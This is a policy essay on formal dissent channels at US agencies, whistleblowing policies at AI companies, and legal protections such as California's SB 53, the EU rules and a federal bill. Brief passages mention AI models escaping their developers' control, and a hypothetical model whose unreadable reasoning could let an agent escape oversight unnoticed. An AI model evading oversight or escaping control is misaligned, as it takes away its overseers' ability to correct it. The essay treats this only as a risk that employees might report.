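A formal dissent channel specifies who receives an objection, who must answer it and by when. The resulting dissent record is a dated written objection, kept with the decision it concerns, and includes a reply from the decision-makers. The US State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA all have such channels. They seem better at giving critics a hearing than at changing decisions.

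### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In February 1971, the State Department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, but the department didn't tell them where to send it. That April, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and 20 of his staff protested against American silence over the Pakistani army's killing of civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Blood lost his post, and President Nixon didn't change his policy.

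The State Department formally created the Dissent Channel on 8 April 1972 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). Employees use it to write to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, and supervisors can't stop or alter their messages. The planning staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, but that reply can simply be that the policy will stay as it is.

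The department doesn't publish the messages, so outsiders can't properly measure their effect. The Congressional Research Service (2017) looked at the few that became public and concluded that such messages may rarely influence foreign policy. But the Foreign Service Journal (2011), published by the diplomats' own association, credited some of the hundreds sent with changing policy. In July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to urge a faster evacuation. They received an answer, but Kabul fell on 15 August, before most of the evacuation had happened.

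Some diplomats are also afraid to use the channel. When a junior officer in Mexico who was thinking of writing a dissent asked earlier dissenters for advice, one who had won an award for his replied, "I probably wouldn't do it" (The Foreign Service Journal (2015)).

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, gives its staff two formal ways to object. Employees can file a "non-concurrence" before managers make a final decision (NRC, 2014). Once the agency has an official position, they can submit a differing professional opinion.

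The current rules are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023). The objector describes the agency's position, her own view, the consequences of not adopting it, and the alternatives. A panel, normally of three people with relevant expertise, then examines the case. She can suggest members, and the panel normally includes one of the people she suggests. Panel members shouldn't have authority over her, and they are told to ignore her possible motives.

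The senior manager who decides doesn't have to follow the panel's report but must give reasons, and an employee can appeal. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, about ten months in all. It keeps the case file for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website. Managers decide whether the public can see a file.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this a resolution mechanism because it is meant to settle the disputed question. The State Department's channel is closer to a reporting mechanism, which only ensures that leaders know about the disagreement.

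In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the NRC process to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. Outsiders can now read both sides of the argument, which they can't normally do after a dispute inside an AI company.

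Yet many NRC employees have distrusted the system. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an internal survey on non-concurrence in which 75% of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting. The survey doesn't prove that the objections caused the bad reviews, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the agency, cites surveys in which only 15% of the wider workforce said they would use the differing-opinion programme to raise a safety concern.

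The official who had run both programmes wrote a 100-page internal study of reprisals, which the NRC circulated to staff in January 2018. It became public after Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear safety campaigner, filed a freedom of information request. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) argued that the regulator had the kind of problem it polices at power plants. The NRC took account of the study when it revised its rules in 2023. Two years later, former commissioners and staff at a workshop run by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) were still discussing how to improve the process.

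### NASA after Columbia

While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in 2003, engineers asked for pictures of the wing that a piece of foam had struck during launch. Managers refused. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strongly worded e-mail protesting the decision but never sent it.

NASA later wrote formal dissent into its management rules. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a higher-level review. For a review, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management and can go as far as the head of the agency. NASA also set up technical authorities, who are engineers and safety officials whose funding and chain of command are separate from those of the projects they check.

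Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recorded that they were "no-go" for launch, because foam might still damage the vehicle. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained his decision publicly. The two men chose not to appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove them wrong, because even a very risky launch will usually succeed. Unlike Rocha's unsent e-mail, which nobody had to answer, their dissent was on record, so everyone knew who had objected, on what grounds, and who had taken responsibility.

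Much less evidence exists on how ordinary NASA engineers fare. In 2020, *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviewed channels at six agencies, including these three. Many federal employees called the channels a waste of time or feared retaliation, though some who had used them reported no retaliation. One of the report's investigators told Federal News Network that staff rarely use the channels. This could be because colleagues settle most disagreements informally, but the NRC surveys suggest that fear is at least part of the reason.

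### What AI companies offer

OpenAI's revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published on 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report misconduct to a manager, the human resources, legal or compliance teams, or an anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) says began in April 2024. They can also report safety concerns that don't involve misconduct, such as gaps in testing or weak safeguards.

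OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern they reasonably believe is justified. Staff can report concerns to a government authority without telling the company first. Confidentiality agreements still bar them from revealing trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law shields from retaliation.

The company treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns and says the review is not "a formal investigation". The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or to the Safety and Security Committee. This is partly reasonable, because people can disagree about a model's risks in good faith. But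 an employee who reports a dangerous model has a weaker claim to a timely answer than one who reports even minor misconduct.

Another weakness is that OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to do both, but poor reviews were what the NRC's objectors complained about, and it is hard to show that a bad review was dishonest.

The policy also lists the use of "non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct, so OpenAI had a written rule against this nine months before it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. But the policy doesn't name the approved channels or explain how to work with outside evaluators, which the three asked the company to clarify.

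In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, along with figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers that had published its policy. Anthropic has since published its rules for reporting breaches of its safety framework. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to check its own compliance, but couldn't tell how these rules fit with the company's policies on other concerns. An employee who thinks a decision is dangerous but allowed by the framework would need to know how they fit together.

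Anthropic described its wider policy in more detail when it answered questions from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protect people who report in good faith, even if those people aren't certain of a violation. These are the companies' own descriptions, and an employee may find it hard to rely on a survey answer if she can't point to the policy behind it.

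### How the safety frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion, speak-up culture, called for clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to maintain a culture in which employees speak up about non-compliance.

| Company | Score | What its safety framework offered |
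|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer in charge |
| xAI | 75% | Protection for people who report breaches, including to government about imminent threats |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblowing policy, but no commitment against retaliation |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | Nothing that earned credit |
| Meta | 0% | Nothing that earned credit |

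Among the others, G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% and Microsoft 75%. The researchers disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework.

Stelling and colleagues graded what each company had written in one document, and they warn that the document may not match practice. OpenAI lost marks although a separate policy forbids retaliation. Google and Meta forbid it in their general codes of conduct, so their staff may still have somewhere to raise concerns despite the zero score. xAI's high score has little bearing on the allegations that AIWI has collected from its staff. Speak-up culture counts for less than 1% of the total grade, so a company could ignore it and hardly fall in the ranking.

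### What a dissent record should contain

None of these company policies clearly requires a written answer to a safety objection before a launch. A record that includes such an answer could look like this.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision | The exact choice, its date and the person responsible for it |
| Objection | What the objector thinks is wrong and what she would do instead |
| Evidence | Test results and other data, including what remains uncertain |
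| Forecast harm | An event that others can check, with a probability and a date |
| Reply and deadline | Written reasons and a competing forecast from the decision-maker, before the launch, or within ten working days if the product is already out |
| Keeper | An office that doesn't report to the decision-maker, such as the secretary of the board's safety committee |
| Readers outside management | The board's safety committee at once, embedded evaluators on request, and regulators where the law allows |
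| Release | Yearly figures on objections and outcomes, a public summary after one year, and the full text after three, with every redaction marked |

The first four fields resemble the NRC's form, except that the NRC asks for ratings of high, medium or low instead of a probability. The deadline has to be much shorter than the NRC's, because an AI company may launch a product nine days after a tester finds a fault. The decision-maker needn't agree with the objector but must answer the objection before launching.

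Recording probabilities in dissent records makes it possible to learn from many records at once. Suppose a company overrules 20 objections in which the objectors put the chance of harm at 30% and managers put it at 5%. If the managers are right, about one harm should occur. If six occur, the managers were almost certainly too confident, because with a 5% chance of harm in each case, the probability of six or more is only about 1 in 3,000 (assuming the cases are independent).

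### One launch, from objection to review

The invented tester from the start finds shortly before a launch that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in long conversations. Six of her 400 test conversations, or 1.5%, included a dangerous dose. In her dissent record, she proposes that the chatbot end medical conversations after 50 messages until engineers fix the fault. She predicts, with 80% confidence, that the rate among real users will be above 1% in the first month.

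The product director answers four days later. He points out that testers had steered the conversations towards medicines, and he expects a rate of about 0.3% in ordinary use. He also thinks the limit would cut off people who need help. He rejects the proposal, but agrees that staff will check 1,000 long medical conversations three weeks after launch, and that the company will impose the limit if the rate is above 1%.

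The chatbot launches on time. Staff find 14 dangerous answers in the 1,000 conversations, compared with the roughly three implied by the director's forecast. The company imposes the limit that week. After 90 days, a reviewer who had no part in the decision reads the file. She concludes that the director's argument was sensible but wrong, and that he could have tested it on conversations with the previous model before the launch. The company makes that test a requirement for the next launch.

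The tester didn't stop the launch, and some users got bad advice for three weeks. But without the record, staff might have taken 1.4% as the normal rate, much as NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring erosion.

### What could go wrong

Company lawyers would dislike such a file, because a jury could see from it that an employee predicted the harm and the company launched anyway. One reply is that much of this evidence already exists in e-mails and chat messages, which a court can order the company to hand over. It seems plausible that a reasoned answer to the dissent would also help the company show that it took the risk seriously, but there is little evidence on whether dissent records help or hurt companies in court. Employees can avoid some of the legal risk by keeping to facts and forecasts.

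Dissent messages can also leak. In January 2017 a draft message opposing President Trump's travel ban reached the press before diplomats had formally submitted it. About 1,000 diplomats signed it, and the White House spokesman said they should "get with the program or they can go". An AI company could put technical secrets in a separate annex with fewer readers, as the NRC restricts access to open cases. Supporters of the right-to-warn principles argued that a good internal channel would make leaks less likely, but nobody has shown this for AI companies.

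There is stronger evidence for the worry that a channel can take in criticism without changing anything. A manager may tell a critic to fill in the form and then consider the matter closed. The State Department has required substantive replies for decades, so a deadline alone doesn't prevent this. Reviewers from outside the decision-maker's team might help, and so might the yearly figures that AIWI wants companies to publish. If a company received 40 objections and changed nothing, its directors could at least ask why, though managers might respond by accepting a few trivial objections.

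Objectors may also be easy to identify. If only four people ran a test, an unsigned objection based on it narrows the likely authors to those four. The NRC lets a manager submit an opinion on an employee's behalf, but warns that this can't always protect the employee's identity. OpenAI says it can't see the metadata of anonymous reports, but a report's content can still identify its author.

AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Using the company's own channel therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The figure doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going outside, because most people report internally first.

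A company could make objectors less conspicuous by asking every reviewer to record agreement, reluctant acceptance or dissent before each launch. It could also assign someone to argue against the launch, so that criticism is part of the job. But in experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who genuinely disagreed prompted more original thinking than assigned devil's advocates, so the company would still need reviewers who believe the product is dangerous.

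If managers punish an employee for dissenting despite a policy that protects dissent, the policy may be of little use to her, because company policies usually don't create rights that courts will enforce. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that even for federal employees, the government's Office of Special Counsel describes legal protection for using a dissent channel as "untested".

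## Legal protection for employees who report AI risks

For firmer protection than a company policy offers, an employee needs a statute that covers her particular report. But as the right-to-warn letter points out, most whistleblower statutes cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers arise from legal conduct.

California began to close this gap in January 2026, and the European Union followed in August. Congress has considered but not passed a bill that is broader than California's law in most respects. None of the three measures clearly protects a researcher who takes a concern to an outside evaluator, although evaluators are often the outsiders best able to judge it.

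### Dangerous but legal

Suppose an engineer believes her company's new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, but no rule forbids releasing it. If she warns a government agency and loses her job, an ordinary whistleblower law probably won't help her.

Federal law protects only some employees who report AI risks. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from federal employees, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer could perhaps use it if her company lied to shareholders about its safety tests, but not if the company admitted to them that it had skipped the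 tests.

New York protects whistleblowers more broadly than most states. Its law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law.

### California's SB 53, clause by clause

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Its employee protections, in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw), apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A few duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

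California's SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include injuries that follow the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger can't be sure she qualifies. Contractors don't qualify, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill would have protected them, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

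A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Even a well-documented warning about a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of vulnerable users to harm themselves, one at a time, would not fit this definition.

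The second kind is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, though the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. An older California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to a government agency, so staff outside the covered group can report these violations too.

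This partly addresses the right-to-warn signers' concern. If a large developer promises six weeks of testing in its framework and tests for only one, an employee can now report a breach of state law. But the rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, because an employee can't report a breach if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, including through the office's whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The permitted recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators. Developers can no longer use confidentiality agreements or other contracts to block these reports.

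Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. The channel accepts concerns raised in good faith, but the ban on retaliation only protects employees who have "reasonable cause" for their belief, which is a higher standard. An employee with an honest but weakly supported suspicion can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if her manager identifies and punishes her.

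The rules on proof are the best part of SB 53 for employees. A dismissed employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This requires much more certainty than the usual civil standard, where anything above 50% is enough. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway, the company would succeed on the usual standard but fail under SB 53.

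An employee who wins her lawsuit can recover damages, and the court may order the company to pay her lawyers. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues in deciding whether to grant it. The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in about ten minutes, so the employee's lawsuit is a much larger threat than the fine.

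### The European rules

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of that act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. For about the first eight months, however, they could not rely on Article 87 if their employer found out they had used it.

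The directive protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers former staff, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and people who help a whistleblower. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers this important in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

Employees who report a danger are protected only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the AI Act or defeated its purpose. But the act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking it, even if nobody expects 50 deaths in one incident.

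Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, employees can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They can go public if neither takes appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Once an employee shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its decision. However, the directive works through the employment laws of the 27 member states. A researcher in California can send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe, but European law probably won't protect her job.

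### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three of them Democrats, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors of any business, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. It would protect them when they report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system. It would also protect reports of a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

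Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the words "appropriately respond", because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that her employer had handled it badly, and a company could call almost any response appropriate. They expect courts to take years to settle what the phrase means. Their worry seems justified, though the requirement to show only a reasonable belief should reduce the problem.

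The bill also does not cover violations of state AI law, unless they involve a danger of this kind. Federal protection would therefore be weaker for AI staff if Congress overrode state rules without replacing them. In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), the signatories asked Congress to leave state law in place and add to it.

The bill has broad support but has made little progress. Twenty-two groups urged the Senate's health and labour committee to act on it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the National Whistleblower Center's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that the bill stalled there. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill.

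In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The failure doesn't show that most senators oppose it. Earlier in September, Senator Rand Paul had stopped another bill, which would have required AI companies to install an emergency off switch, and proposed a committee to study the risks first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

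Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a party eager to investigate technology companies. But bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce this one, and Grassley's party will no longer control the committees. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a House seat, includes AI whistleblower protection in his plans, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). President Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

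| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force | Not passed |
| Who | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone with a work connection to the company | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and poorly handled dangers |
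| Recipients outside the company | Attorney general or a federal authority | Authorities, or the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| What the employer must prove | Clear and convincing evidence of a legitimate reason | That it had properly justified grounds | Clear and convincing evidence of a legitimate reason |
| Main remedies | Damages, legal fees and early court orders | Compensation and early court orders, with details set by each country | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

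### One dismissal under three laws

Applying the three laws to a hypothetical case shows their limits. This analysis is based on the text of the laws and is not a legal finding.

A safety researcher at a large AI company learns that its next model will reason in a form people can't read. She thinks an agent built on it could escape control without anyone noticing. She describes the design to a nonprofit evaluator, and the company dismisses her for doing so. She works in California for the purposes of the two American laws and in Paris for the European one. (The case resembles OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals in outline, but the facts of those are in dispute.)

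| Element | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she a protected person? | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Can she report this danger? | Uncertain, since she must link the design to a catastrophe of the required size | Possibly, if she reasonably believes the company failed to assess or reduce the risk | Uncertain, since she must also show a poor response |
| Can she report it to the evaluator? | No | Probably not | No |

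The clearest problem under all three laws is that she told an evaluator. If she had said the same things to the attorney general, the AI Office or a senator, she would have had at least an arguable case. The outcome under European law is slightly less certain because the directive allows some public disclosures, but a private conversation doesn't put information in the public domain.

Her position would be stronger if she had also warned her manager about the design. That warning could be a protected disclosure, and she could argue that it contributed to her dismissal. The company would reply that it dismissed her for revealing a secret and would have done so even without the warning. SB 53 would require strong evidence for that claim, but the conversation with the evaluator might provide it.

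Legislators had a reason to limit who can receive reports, since officials have legal duties to protect confidential information that a nonprofit may not have. But the attorney general's office may have nobody who can tell whether unreadable reasoning is dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. The researcher could therefore follow SB 53 exactly and keep her job without her report changing anything.

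A legislature could add evaluators to the list of recipients if a regulator has approved them and they accept a duty of secrecy. European companies may not need to wait for such a law, because the directive lets an outside organisation run a company's internal reporting channel. If a company gave an evaluator that role, an employee who reported a concern to it would be making an internal report.

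The evaluators' staff also need protection. Someone who tests a model for a nonprofit may discover that the developer has misreported the results, but she isn't the developer's employee or contractor. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The change would be important because a developer can punish an evaluator without dismissing anyone, by cutting off access.

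### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied why people report wrongdoing and what happens to them afterwards. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and the other on Wikipedia. They usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching each case in interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

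Seventeen of the whistleblowers (57%) clearly suffered retaliation. The researchers lacked the information to settle three more cases, which would raise the share to 67% if counted. Four people received death threats. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others, and only 13% reported anonymously. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but over 80% made their last one to someone outside it.

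Sampling from famous cases distorts these figures. Beri and Baker warn that anonymous whistleblowers are probably rare in their sample because newspapers prefer stories with a named person. The retaliation figure may have a similar problem. If employers retaliated after 200 of 1,000 reports, and one in ten of those cases became famous, compared with one in 50 of the others, lists of famous cases would contain 20 with retaliation and 16 without. A researcher who sampled from those lists would find a retaliation rate of about 56%, when the true rate was 20%.

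The sample also contains only people whose reports had some effect. Like AIWI's collection, it leaves out employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem and those who never spoke up. One in five cases comes from the intelligence services, where leaking can be a crime, so they are only loosely comparable to cases at a software company.

Some of the findings fit other research that Beri and Baker cite. A study of whistleblowers in general also found them moving towards outside recipients, and pharmaceutical whistleblowers in another study named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, though the researchers tried to allow for it by comparing several accounts of each case. The study is good evidence that people who report serious wrongdoing can suffer badly for it, but it doesn't show how likely a particular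 AI researcher is to face retaliation.

### Should whistleblowers earn money?

At best, legal protection leaves an employee as well off as she was before she spoke up. A financial award could leave her better off, and Beri and Baker recommend one for AI whistleblowers. Their model is the SEC's programme, which pays awards of 10% to 30% and by their account recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That total doesn't show how much the awards added, since some people would have sent tips without them.

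Money was a motive in 27% of the 30 cases, even though awards were rarely available. The sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent because they couldn't afford to speak, and those are the people an award is meant to reach. Awards could therefore still be useful even if most whistleblowers act on principle. There is also some evidence that payment doesn't drive out conscience. Subjects in the pharmaceutical study could receive 15% to 25% of what the government recovered, and they still gave moral reasons.

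Basing the award on the size of the fine creates a difficulty for AI. SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation, so an award on the SEC's scale would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the value of the shares Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose at OpenAI. The AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a model developer's worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, and an award of a tenth of that would be €60 million. But the directive doesn't require European countries to pay awards.

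Awards paid as a share of penalties also don't help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because the company pays no penalty. The government could instead pay fixed sums from a public fund for warnings that prove valuable, but an official would then have to judge how much harm a warning had prevented.

The federal bill offers no awards, but The Legal 500 notes that an employee may already be able to use the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A company that sold its model to a federal agency with false assurances about safety might face such a suit.

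### False reports, secrets and delay

Employers worry that staff will abuse these laws. Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety report first and then describe the dismissal as retaliation. Employees must reasonably believe what they report, which excludes invented dangers, and under SB 53 a temporary order doesn't stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. Still, a manager who has a good reason but kept poor records may fail to prove it clearly, so the law will sometimes protect a bad employee.

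One of the amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose would increase this burden. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, courts would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. That seems fair for an engineer who reports one concern in five years, but safety researchers raise concerns routinely, so the presumption would apply to them almost permanently.

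Awards also tempt employees to wait while a violation and the likely fine grow. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. It pays only when a tip leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties, so a false report earns nothing.

The risk to trade secrets is a stronger objection. The laws deal with it mainly by listing who may receive a report. In California, officials must also consider the risks to trade secrets and security before they share a company's incident report with legislators or other agencies, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Federal trade secret law also gives people immunity when they confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law, but this immunity doesn't clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

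Foreign spies want the same information, and the government is asking companies to watch their staff more closely. A Senate bill from September 2026 would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report on how they vet employees and prevent insider threats, and to disclose acute security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Such rules are reasonable, but monitoring software can flag an employee who sends internal documents to a regulator as a possible thief. S. 5601 could state that a protected disclosure is not a security incident. Whistleblowers can also improve security by reporting that a model would be easy to steal, and Grassley's bill protects those who do.

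Delay may be the most serious weakness. Under Grassley's bill, a fired employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court only if the department had made no final decision within 180 days. A trial might then take years, during which the company could release several new models. The department's early record under Sarbanes-Oxley is also discouraging. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by the law's sponsors, including Grassley, that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

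Double back pay would compensate for some of the wait. A researcher with a salary of $300,000 who won after two years would receive $1.2 million plus interest. But much of her pay may have been in unvested shares, and Gitau and colleagues say courts disagree about whether employees can recover those.

A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual American work visa for engineers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another employer, change her status or leave the country. She could have to leave four months before Grassley's bill would let her sue. SB 53 is better for her because a judge can issue a temporary order once there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If the order kept her on the payroll, she might be able to stay in the country while the case continued, even if the company no longer gave her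 access to its models.
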